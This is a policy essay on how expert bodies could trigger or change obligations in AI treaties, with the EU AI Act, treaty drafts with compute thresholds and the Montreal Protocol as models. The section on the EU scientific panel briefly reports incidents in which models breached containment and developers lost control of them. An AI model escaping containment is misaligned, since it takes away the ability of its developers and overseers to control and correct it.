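# Letting Scientific Bodies Trigger Binding Obligations in International AI Agreements

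## What does it mean for a scientific body to trigger a treaty obligation?

A scientific trigger in a treaty is an expert finding that brings an obligation into effect or changes one, under rules that governments have agreed to beforehand. Most treaties have no such trigger, so governments negotiate any response to what experts report. Under some proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), a technical body would decide when AI systems had reached a dangerous level of ability, and stricter rules would then apply in every member state without new treaty negotiations. A technical body here means a standing group of experts or an expert secretariat that the treaty assigns to assess evidence.

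The case for such an arrangement starts from how slowly treaties change. International law rests on consent, so by default a change to a treaty binds only the states that accept it. States usually accept a change by ratifying it, which means the government formally confirms that it agrees to be bound, often after a vote in parliament. According to *Conventions*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization (IMO, the UN agency for shipping), many states prefer to sign first and ratify later because the delay gives them time to pass the necessary laws and meet constitutional requirements.

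Treaty amendments that need governments' acceptance can take years to enter into force. In December 2012, governments adopted the Doha Amendment, which extended the emission limits of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The amendment needed acceptance from 144 parties, three quarters of the total, according to the UN's climate secretariat, UNFCCC. Nigeria supplied the last acceptance in October 2020, hours before the deadline, according to Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020), and the amendment took effect just as it was about to expire. Such delays also occur outside climate politics. An amendment to the founding treaty of the International Maritime Organization, which i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* dates to November 1993, entered into force in November 2002.

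The first binding international treaty on AI follows the traditional pattern. In June 2026 the Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation of European states, counted 21 signatories to its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. But the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. According to the text reproduced by lagen.nu, an approved amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

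AI capabilities change within months, and in ways that weaken fixed rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would halt work towards AI far more intelligent than humans. It notes that better algorithms and data rapidly raise the capability developers can get from a given amount of computation. Unless a limit on computation is updated, it therefore allows more capable AI over time.

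### Four ways to change what states owe

States ordinarily change their treaty obligations by amending the treaty, normally in two stages. The parties adopt a new text, by consensus or by a vote, and each government then decides whether to ratify it. A state that does nothing usually stays under the old rules.

An adjustment changes the level of a limit that the treaty already contains, and it binds all parties without new ratification. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty that allows adjustments.

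Tacit acceptance keeps the second stage but treats silence as consent, so a change takes effect unless states object within a fixed time. Under the 1974 convention on safety at sea, SOLAS, an amendment to most of the technical annexes counts as accepted two years after governments receive it, unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The IMO's safety committee can shorten the two years to one. The IMO reports that amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. The previous version of SOLAS, from 1960, required explicit acceptances, and none of the amendments that states adopted to it between 1966 and 1973 received enough. Under tacit acceptance, states evidently seldom object. One set of changes to MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, had drawn a single objection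 by the deadline in August 1999, according to a treaty database at the University of Oregon.

A state that uses an opt-out exempts only itself from a change, and the other states remain bound. Under the SOLAS rule, by contrast, enough objections stop the change for everyone. Many treaties combine tacit acceptance with an opt-out, a combination that fisheries treaties call the objection procedure.

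If states can stay outside changes to a treaty, different rules can apply between different pairs of states. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) gives the example of the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals. By the time of the paper's count, the parties had added 20 substances, of which Australia had accepted none, India eight and China eleven. The paper also shows how quickly these gaps multiply. A treaty among six states creates 15 pairs of states with obligations to each other. If one state does not accept a change, the old rules still govern five of those pairs, and if two do not, nine. For AI, counting pairs may understate the problem, because the one state that opts out could be where the leading developers work.

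### How common are changes without ratification?

Environmental law has the best statistics, because its treaties have had to keep up with science for decades. Bélanger and Morin examined 691 multilateral environmental agreements signed between 1857 and 2015. Just under half, 335, have their own amendment rules. Together these contain 491 separate amendment procedures, which they sort into four families.

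| Family | What a change requires | Whom it binds | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | Consent of every party | Everyone | About a third | 0.87 |
| Soft Veto | Unanimity or consensus to adopt | States that do not stay outside | 20% | 0.62 |
| Soft Majority | A majority to adopt | States that do not stay outside | 39% | 2.75 |
| Hard Majority | A majority to adopt | Everyone who remains in the treaty | 6% | 1.40 |

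So more than half of the procedures still give each state a veto over the change itself. Silence more often counts as consent for annexes, the technical lists and schedules at the back of a treaty. Of the 163 procedures that apply only to annexes, 69 (42%) bind every party that fails to object, by a count from Bélanger and Morin's published data. Only 5 of the 328 procedures that cover a treaty's main text do so. According to a brief by the Center for International Environmental Law, changes to annexes also generally need one step, while changes to the treaty proper need two. Governments seem willing to let silence bind them on a list of chemicals or species, but hardly ever on a treaty's main terms. Negotiators who want an AI treaty to allow quick updates would do well to put its thresholds in an annex.

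Far fewer procedures, only 16 of the 491, can bind a state that neither agrees nor leaves. Most of those 16 concern minor matters or states with little at stake. Where the subject is important, the parties have never successfully amended the treaty.

The last column of the table does not prove that majority rules cause treaties to adapt. Soft Majority treaties tend to have more members, and many of their procedures deal with annexes, which need frequent updating anyway. There is also no sign that states have grown more willing to give up control, since the mix of families has barely changed over the decades. Treaties that include the United States or Russia lean towards the Hard Veto. Those that include China lean towards the Soft Majority, though partly because China tends to join large treaties and stay out of small ones. An AI agreement would need the United States and China above all,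 which is awkward because states with that much bargaining power have usually kept a veto.

None of these figures measures the power of experts. Under tacit acceptance at the IMO, governments adopt an amendment and then accept it by not objecting. Political scientists call this pooling, the transfer of authority to a collective body of one's peers, and distinguish it from delegation, in which states hand a decision to someone else. Bélanger and Morin note that researchers who looked for true delegation in amendment rules found few cases, if any. There is therefore much more precedent for quick amendment procedures than for letting scientists make the decisions that governments now vote on.

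### Five degrees of expert power

Between a report that governments may ignore and a ruling that they cannot stop there is a range of arrangements. Five degrees cover most of it:

1. Advice only. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses the evidence on warming, and governments remain free to do nothing about it.
2. A proposal without which the political body cannot act. Under the 1961 drug convention a commission of governments can add a substance to the control lists only if the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended it.
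3. A determinative finding, meaning a finding of fact that the political body must accept, although it still votes on the consequences. WHO's medical and scientific assessments have this status under the 1971 convention on psychotropic drugs.
4. A finding that takes effect unless states block it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, decisions of the technical body stand unless a member of the governing council vetoes them.
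5. A finding that takes effect automatically. Some fisheries commissions come close with a management procedure, a formula tested and agreed in advance that turns monitoring data into a catch limit, though the commission normally still adopts the resulting number.

A single treaty can give a scientific body different degrees of power at different times. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of its technical body change the limits on computation immediately if inaction would pose a security risk. The change needs no government approval at first, but it lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council decides by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. The experts can therefore act quickly in an emergency, but they cannot make tighter rules last if either country objects.

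Legal form also has limits that no drafting can remove. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an agreement that relies on AI chips with built-in mechanisms for enforcing rules. Chips and clusters too weak to need these mechanisms would be exempt, and someone would have to set the threshold. Nothing would physically stop a country with its own chip industry from ignoring that threshold, so the paper concludes that countries would have to renegotiate thresholds continuously. The same concern applies to the fourth and fifth degrees. An automatic trigger spares governments from having to agree each time the rules tighten, but they must still want to remain in the system afterwards.

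### Three decisions inside one threshold

People who propose that scientists should "set the threshold" may mean any of three decisions: where the threshold lies, whether a given system has crossed it, and what must happen next. A treaty can give each decision to a different body. Governments might set the threshold at a conference, engineers might test a system against it, and a smaller council of governments might choose the response. The law of the sea already divides responsibility in roughly this way for the outer edge of the continental shelf, where a commission of scientists checks a coastal state's data against a formula in the treaty.

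How much power each decision gives a scientific body depends on the kind of threshold involved. A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI system at which extra obligations apply, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. Compute serves as a proxy for capability because it is easier to measure and developers can estimate it before training starts.

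Deciding whether a system has crossed a compute threshold is a mostly clerical task, and the real power lies in choosing the number. Scher and colleagues write their numbers into the treaty's definitions. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. States must report runs in that range before they begin, and the technical body, the United States and China all take part in checking. The technical body may change the thresholds under the emergency rule, but it has no say over what happens when a run exceeds the upper threshold, because the treaty already specifies the consequences.

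A capability threshold shifts power to whoever examines the system. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one by Cass-Beggs and others that draws its lines at "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk. Governments could quickly agree on those words, but the treaty's effect would depend on the people who decide whether a particular model poses an unacceptable risk. A body with no formal role in setting the line could end up with more influence than the conference that set it. The campaign group PauseAI proposes to include systems that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4, a model from 2023, but concedes that capabilities are hard to predict and that the line may be hard to enforce.

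Plans can attach different consequences to the same compute threshold. According to the same review, Scher and colleagues would ban training at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, while Miotti and Wasil would move it into a multinational consortium. Bilge would send models to a joint international laboratory from 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and ban them from 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A technical body that moved the 10<sup>24</sup> threshold would change who may build a model under Miotti and Wasil's plan, and whether anyone may build it under Scher and colleagues' plan. Governments could reasonably trust the same experts with the first decision but not the second.

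Whether states should trust a scientific body depends partly on its legitimacy. A body is legitimate when those who must live with its decisions have good reason to accept its right to make them. Accurate findings help, as do fair procedures and some way of holding the experts to account. Trust also depends on the risk of capture, the steering of a body's findings towards the interests of those it judges, those who fund it or those who control its appointments. The arrangements that hold a body to account can also expose it to capture. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council appoints the head of the technical body and can recall that person at any time, and the council's members pay the regular budget. The council's first two members are also home to most of the developers whose work the body would restrict.

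## What do AI laws and treaty drafts already leave to technical bodies?

The European Union's AI Act gives independent scientists a formal role in deciding which AI models face extra duties. They can warn the European Commission, the EU's executive, about a model, but the Commission decides whether to act. Treaty drafts by researchers would give experts much more power. Governments' proposals are more cautious, though in September 2026 a group of leaders suggested an international body that would convene states when AI crossed a capability threshold.

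### How an alert works under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's extra duties apply to developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to establish, the Act presumes it for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The presumption requires no scientific finding, and the Commission decides whether to grant an exception.

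The Commission can also change the number by a delegated act, a kind of EU rule that enters into force unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months. EU law therefore already lets a threshold decision stand unless political bodies block it, but the power to make that decision belongs to the executive rather than to scientists. American drafters made a similar choice. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order left revision of its compute threshold to the Secretary of Commerce, and that a California bill, SB 1047, left it to a state agency. President Trump later revoked the order, and California's governor vetoed the bill.

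A compute threshold misses capable models that developers train cheaply. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Their treaty would prohibit new training runs of that size, yet both models fall below the EU's presumption. For such cases the Act relies on a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, a group of 60 experts. The European Commission's *Article 90* and the neighbouring articles of the Act set out the procedure:

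1. The panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU, or that it meets the conditions in Article 51.
2. The panel sends a reasoned alert to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, with the relevant facts and a contact at the developer.
3. The Commission informs the AI Board, on which member states sit. It may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model itself.
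4. Under Article 52, the Commission may designate the model as one with systemic risk. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.
5. Designation brings the duties in Article 55. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The Commission may investigate or designate a model after an alert, but it does not have to do either. Article 90 sets no deadline for a response and does not specify the majority by which the panel must approve an alert. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. The panel's legal power is therefore only advisory, the weakest of the five degrees. In practice, an alert may be harder to ignore than an ordinary report, because if the model later caused harm, the Commission would have to explain why it had not responded to a reasoned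 warning.

The panel does not appear to have issued an alert in its first six months. The Commission appointed its members in June 2026 and gained the power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff at that point, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so the panel was larger than the unit. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, the European Commission reports. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that panel members have since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it affected the EU and what the company changed as a result.

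The incidents were already public and the Commission was already asking questions, so an alert would have added little. Its absence is therefore weak evidence about the panel. A better test will come when the panel sees a danger that the Commission has overlooked or would prefer not to address.

The panel will also need information that developers have not selected. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, which argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including compute figures. Without such checks, a developer that undercounted its training compute could escape even the automatic part of the system.

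### The UN panel can only advise

The United Nations has its own scientific panel, with a wider remit and less connection to any legal duty. In August 2025, states adopted General Assembly resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel's main product is an annual summary report, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The panel presents the report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum where governments and others discuss AI but do not make binding rules.

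In September 2026, after a serious AI incident, the panel published its first thematic brief, a shorter report on a single subject. Such briefs let it respond to events between annual reports. But no treaty requires governments to act on the panel's findings, even if the panel is unanimous.

The UN Security Council could turn such a warning into law, because its decisions bind all member states. It held a meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, and resolution 79/325 gives the scientists no power to make it act.

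### Who could tighten the limits under the treaty drafts?

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Another version of their treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both versions give the Director-General, who heads the technical body, the thirty-day emergency power over compute thresholds. The experts hold the strongest of the five degrees of power for those thirty days, and after that they can only make a proposal.

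The versions differ over who must approve the change for it to stay in force. Scher and colleagues give the United States and China a veto on the Executive Council. In the website version, the Council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the parties elect. It seeks consensus for 24 hours and then decides by a majority of those present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could keep a new threshold in force. The permanent members have no veto there, so the ten elected members could outvote them.

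Scher and colleagues favor a small council because it reflects where the power over AI development lies, and because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to consent to each change. The second reason holds only while the United States and China agree. If either decided that a tighter threshold was a ploy to hold back its own companies, the threshold would lapse on the thirty-first day, even if the evidence supported it.

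A majority rule avoids that deadlock, but it requires the two leading AI powers to accept limits from states with far less at stake commercially. The website version models its voting on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The IAEA is a weaker precedent than it looks, because its board can decide by majority but has no power to limit the arsenals of the nuclear-armed states that sit on it.

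Thirty days is short compared with the ordinary pace of progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a fixed threshold would allow the equivalent of only about 9% more computation after thirty days. But to hold capability constant over a little more than four years, governments would have to lower the limit from 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to 10<sup>22</sup>, the level at which monitoring now begins in the draft. The draft tries to slow this progress by restricting research into better algorithms.

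The emergency power makes more sense for sudden advances. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. To offset another advance of that size, the Director-General would have to lower the limit from 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to about 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Governments would then have a month to examine the evidence while the tighter limit applied. Without the emergency power, developers could use the new method during that month, and a model is hard to recall once people have copies of it.

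In the website version, the Director-General can also change the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. The cluster limit is the equivalent of 16 H100s, widely used AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, so lowering it might bring small firms and university laboratories under inspection. By changing the research boundaries, one official could make a scientist's current work unlawful overnight. Governments might well refuse to give experts that power, even if they would let them adjust a numerical limit for a month.

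The website version treats lasting changes to technical details differently from lasting changes to the treaty's aims. Under *Article XIV*, the technical secretariat can change definitions and methods of implementation with a majority of the Council. Changing an article's purpose or the voting rules requires an amendment that every party accepts. If the Council recommends the amendment, parties that don't respond within 90 days are counted as accepting it, but a single rejection defeats it.

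Definitions can determine much of a treaty's substance. The draft defines a training run, for example, as any process that optimises a model's parameters, and it excludes methods such as prompting that leave a trained model unchanged. If developers found a way to make models much more capable without changing their parameters, the secretariat might propose widening the definition. Governments would disagree over whether this was a technical update, which needs eight votes if all 15 members take part, or a new prohibition, which any one member could block.

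### Who could stop a developer?

Some proposals would let experts stop a particular project, whereas changing a threshold affects everyone who might cross it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a treaty that would require rigorous oversight of development above a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models, would oversee audits of the models and of each company's security and governance, and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. This proposal is at the automatic end of the scale because the same experts would judge the model and impose the consequence.

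How often the institutes could use this power would depend on whether they had to prove a model dangerous or developers had to prove it safe. The review cites one researcher, Righetti, who recommends tests that would clearly persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a randomised trial of whether it helps non-experts to create a bioweapon. It contrasts this with Miotti and Wasil's proposal to require developers to provide evidence that their models are safe. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so if developers carried the burden of proof, an unconvinced institute could stop almost any advanced model. Institutes that had to prove danger might be unable to stop a dangerous model until they had completed a long trial.

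A network also needs a rule for disagreement. British and American institutes might test the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and its developer would rely on the more favourable one. If any single institute could impose a pause, it could halt work in another country. Requiring all of them to agree would let a government protect its own companies by having its institute object.

The framework convention that Cass-Beggs and others proposed in 2024 for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, sets two levels of risk. According to the same review, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above the "tolerable" level, and nobody could develop models above the "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms became available. Such a ban requires a judgement that a model would be too dangerous and a later judgement that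 the controls have become good enough. Whoever makes the later judgement can end the ban, so the drafters would have to assign that power as carefully as the power to begin it.

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. Its stated aims were cooperation, wider access to AI and better coordination of national rules. The announcement gave no technical body the power to set thresholds or stop a developer.

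### Who decides when to relax the limits?

Most drafts cover imposing limits in much more detail than lifting them. Scher and colleagues suggest that restrictions could end once, among other things, researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and there is an established consensus on methods for keeping superintelligence under control. They leave the details open. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers who would decide that such conditions had been met. Finke reviews eight earlier arrangements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Montreal Protocol, and finds none that specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty.

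Governments could appoint a council of experts and relax the limits only with its approval. Finke objects that the council would have to answer questions on which governments legitimately differ. For example, governments might ask it to estimate the probability of catastrophe over the next 25 years if the limits were lifted. One government may worry most about mass unemployment and another about AI that escapes human control. Even if they agreed with the council about the facts, they might accept different levels of risk. States that foresaw such disputes would see the council as a threat to their sovereignty and be less likely to join.

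The council could have the narrower task of judging only whether researchers had solved technical problems on a list that governments agreed in advance. Finke compares this approach to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. One problem could be to build a capable model that produces no harmful output when testers attack it.

Finke describes an experiment that shows how easily experts could approve such a condition too soon. Paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful content, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A council that had approved the model after the paid tests would have had to withdraw its finding almost immediately, and governments might already have raised the limit by then.

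Finke's own plan is close to the second of the five degrees, because experts would propose terms but governments would make the final decision. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. The parties would have to agree to those conditions, because Finke expects some to find the organisation's terms too lax and others too strict. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

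The proposals also differ in what happens when governments fail to decide:

| Arrangement | What the experts can do | Result if governments take no decision |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Alert the Commission to a model | The alert has no legal effect |
| Scher and colleagues | Change a compute threshold at once | The old threshold returns after thirty days |
| *A Draft of a Treaty* | Change thresholds, cluster sizes and research boundaries at once | The old rules return after thirty days |
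| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Pause development | The pause does not depend on a new treaty decision |
| Finke | Propose conditions for relaxing the limits | The limits end after five years |

These defaults would affect how governments bargain. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the basic limits continue until the parties agree it is safe to lift them, so a country that wants to keep them can refuse to agree. Finke's plan favours a country that wants to resume development, because that country need only reject every set of conditions and decline to extend the agreement.

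### What governments proposed in late 2026

Official proposals are more modest, but one describes a trigger. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the President of the European Commission, signed a statement that the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

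Under this proposal, a finding would lead to a meeting but no new rule, and governments could still do nothing. Unlike advice alone, though, the finding would take away some of their control over when they had to consider the question. The statement does not specify who would set the thresholds or declare that a system had crossed one. Such a trigger is easier for states to accept than an automatic rule because they don't have to bind themselves in advance to consequences they cannot foresee. It would help most when governments agreed on the danger and lacked only an occasion to act.

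Neither the United States nor China signed. The American government was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the time, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, promised to keep seeking an agreement while acknowledging that Washington objected to international rules because of their effect on innovation.

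Canada wants a standing body called a Technology Stability Board. By September, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed an international safety organisation with other governments (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December he said countries needed to set one up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, once chaired. That body coordinates financial regulators and issues standards that do not legally bind its members. If the new board followed the same model, its experts could influence national rules but could not trigger an international obligation.

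A declaration signed in Paris on 9 November leaves binding rules to national authorities. Its first signatories included six governments and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Including the companies helps because they hold the models that evaluators need to examine. Results under the declaration do not trigger binding obligations, but a treaty could hardly attach obligations to test results unless laboratories in different countries measured the same thing in comparable ways.

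Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He also called for credible and independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's own call to action focused on investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to hold governments to the one-year target.

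The Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss global AI governance, though it would take time. However, Congress cannot negotiate a treaty on its own. The president would have to agree to one, and two thirds of the Senate would have to approve it.

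## How does the ozone treaty turn scientific advice into binding cuts?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy ozone, the gas that absorbs harmful ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere. The US Senate has already approved this treaty, under which other governments can tighten American limits without another Senate vote. The parties do this through adjustments, which speed up the cuts. Any adjustment must rest on an assessment, and panels of experts supply the evidence, but governments alone decide whether to make a cut, how deep it should be and when it starts.

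### What the text allows

Article 6 requires the parties to assess the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. Three panels now do this work. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the atmosphere, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies harm to health and ecosystems, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) studies what could replace the chemicals.

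Article 2(9) sets out how governments can then act. The consolidated treaty text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), gives four steps:

1. The secretariat sends a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties make every effort to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by two thirds of the parties present and voting. That total must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed countries voting.
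4. The United Nations notifies all parties, and the adjustment binds them six months later unless the decision sets another date.

There is no opt-out. A government that dislikes an adjustment can comply, break the rules or leave the treaty, which takes a year's notice.

Adjustments usually take more than six months to take effect, because the six months start only when the notice goes out. The parties adopted adjustments on 7 December 1995 that took effect eight months later, on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). That was still much faster than most amendments. An adjustment can change just a few words of the treaty. One from 1995 tightened the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an early substitute for the worst ozone-destroying chemicals, by replacing "three point one" with "two point eight", according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments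 agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The figure is the percentage of a country's past consumption that counts towards its cap.

Adjustments work only for chemicals that the treaty already lists, and adding a new one takes an amendment. The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that don't deplete ozone but do warm the climate. Ten years later, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026). An adjustment would have bound the other 22 as well.

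Adding a chemical to the treaty may originally have been easier. Gallagher (1992), in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, reads the 1987 text as letting the parties put a new chemical under control by a two-thirds vote. The parties deleted that clause in 1990, though they were still willing to be outvoted on how fast to cut chemicals already listed. Under an AI treaty on this model, the parties could lower an existing compute threshold by adjustment, but restrictions on a new kind of research would need ratification.

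The 1987 text also contained an automatic cut. Consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, had to fall to half its 1986 level from mid-1998 unless the parties voted to stop the cut in light of the expert assessments. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, stopping it required the support of two thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for two thirds of the parties' total consumption. Governments had therefore agreed to the cut in advance and put the burden on anyone who wanted to cancel it. They never had to use the option to cancel, because the evidence soon supported the cut.

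### From the ozone hole to a ban on CFCs

When governments signed the treaty in September 1987, scientists had not yet explained the ozone losses they saw over Antarctica each spring. Within weeks, new measurements showed the deepest ozone hole on record. In 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, organised by NASA with UN bodies and others, reported that ozone was disappearing faster than models had predicted, and it implicated CFCs. That March, DuPont, the largest producer, announced it would stop making them.

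The parties held their first meeting in Helsinki in May 1989. According to Gallagher, they heard that chlorine and bromine in the atmosphere would keep rising even if every country joined and complied. More than 80 governments, including some outside the treaty, made a non-binding declaration that they would phase out CFCs by 2000. Four new assessment panels then supplied reports to a working group, which drafted adjustments. The secretariat circulated the drafts in December 1989, in time for the next meeting in June 1990.

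That meeting, in London, adopted a full phase-out, and the parties brought the date forward again in Copenhagen two years later:

| Decision | CFC consumption allowed in developed countries, as a share of 1986 | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Original treaty, September 1987 | 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | January 1989 |
| London, June 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, none from 2000 | March 1991 |
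| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 25% from 1994, none from 1996 | September 1993 |

In just over five years, a promise to halve CFC use became a ban, except for uses the parties agreed were essential. Developing countries had ten more years to comply. The adjustments' effective dates come from the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) and the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

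A binding phase-out came about three years after the Trends Panel's report. That report came from outside the treaty's own panels, and governments had announced their goal before those panels finished their first assessment. The treaty's panels had more influence over the schedule than over the goal. They could show governments which uses industry could give up first and how quickly, so governments could replace a vague promise to act "as soon as possible" with specific dates.

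The London meeting also allows a direct comparison of the two legal routes, because governments used both in the same week and with the same evidence. They adjusted the old limits and adopted an amendment to control ten more CFCs and two solvents. The adjustments became binding on every party in March 1991, while the amendment took effect seventeen months later, in August 1992, and only for the states that had ratified it.

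### A vote that nobody has called

Under the 1987 treaty, the two-thirds majority needed to adopt an adjustment had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so a few large consumers could block a cut. The London Amendment replaced this test with the double majority, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990).

The balance has shifted since then because most of the countries that joined later were developing ones, which now make up roughly 150 of the 198 parties. If every party voted, an adjustment would need 132 votes, so developing countries could supply the two-thirds majority on their own. About 25 developed countries voting together could still block it. The separate majority for developing countries now adds almost no constraint, because even if all 50 or so developed countries voted in favour, more than 80 developing countries,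 over half the group, would have to join them to reach 132.

The parties adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, every time by consensus. The most ambitious recent adjustment, in 2007, accelerated the phase-out of HCFCs, which destroy ozone, though less than CFCs do, and also warm the climate. The Federated States of Micronesia began campaigning for faster cuts that year, with support from Argentina, Brazil, the European Union and the United States. The campaign succeeded in about six months, roughly the minimum notice the treaty requires.

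Developed countries agreed to cut HCFCs by 75% instead of 65% by 2010. Developing countries had been due to freeze their use in 2016 and end it in 2040. They accepted a freeze in 2013, followed by cuts of 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020 and 67.5% by 2025, and an end to most use by 2030. In return they received a promise of stable and sufficient funding. They also kept an allowance for servicing existing equipment, averaging 2.5% of their earlier level a year from 2030 to 2040. In July 2025 the parties agreed to leave that allowance unchanged, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

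The possibility of a vote probably helped. A government that expects to lose has reason to bargain for money, time or an exemption while the others still want its agreement. The majority also has reason to make concessions, since a large producer could withdraw if pushed too hard. But the record is also consistent with governments only bringing forward adjustments that no important country opposes, in which case the voting rule has done little. Without a failed proposal or a close vote, it is hard to tell these explanations apart. The terms of the 2007 deal favour the first, because developing countries accepted an end date ten years earlier and got something in return.

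Adjustments can also loosen the rules. The last one, adopted in Quito in 2018, let developed countries use their small remaining allowance of HCFCs for more purposes, such as servicing existing fire-suppression equipment. The same fast procedure can therefore correct a limit that turns out to be too strict.

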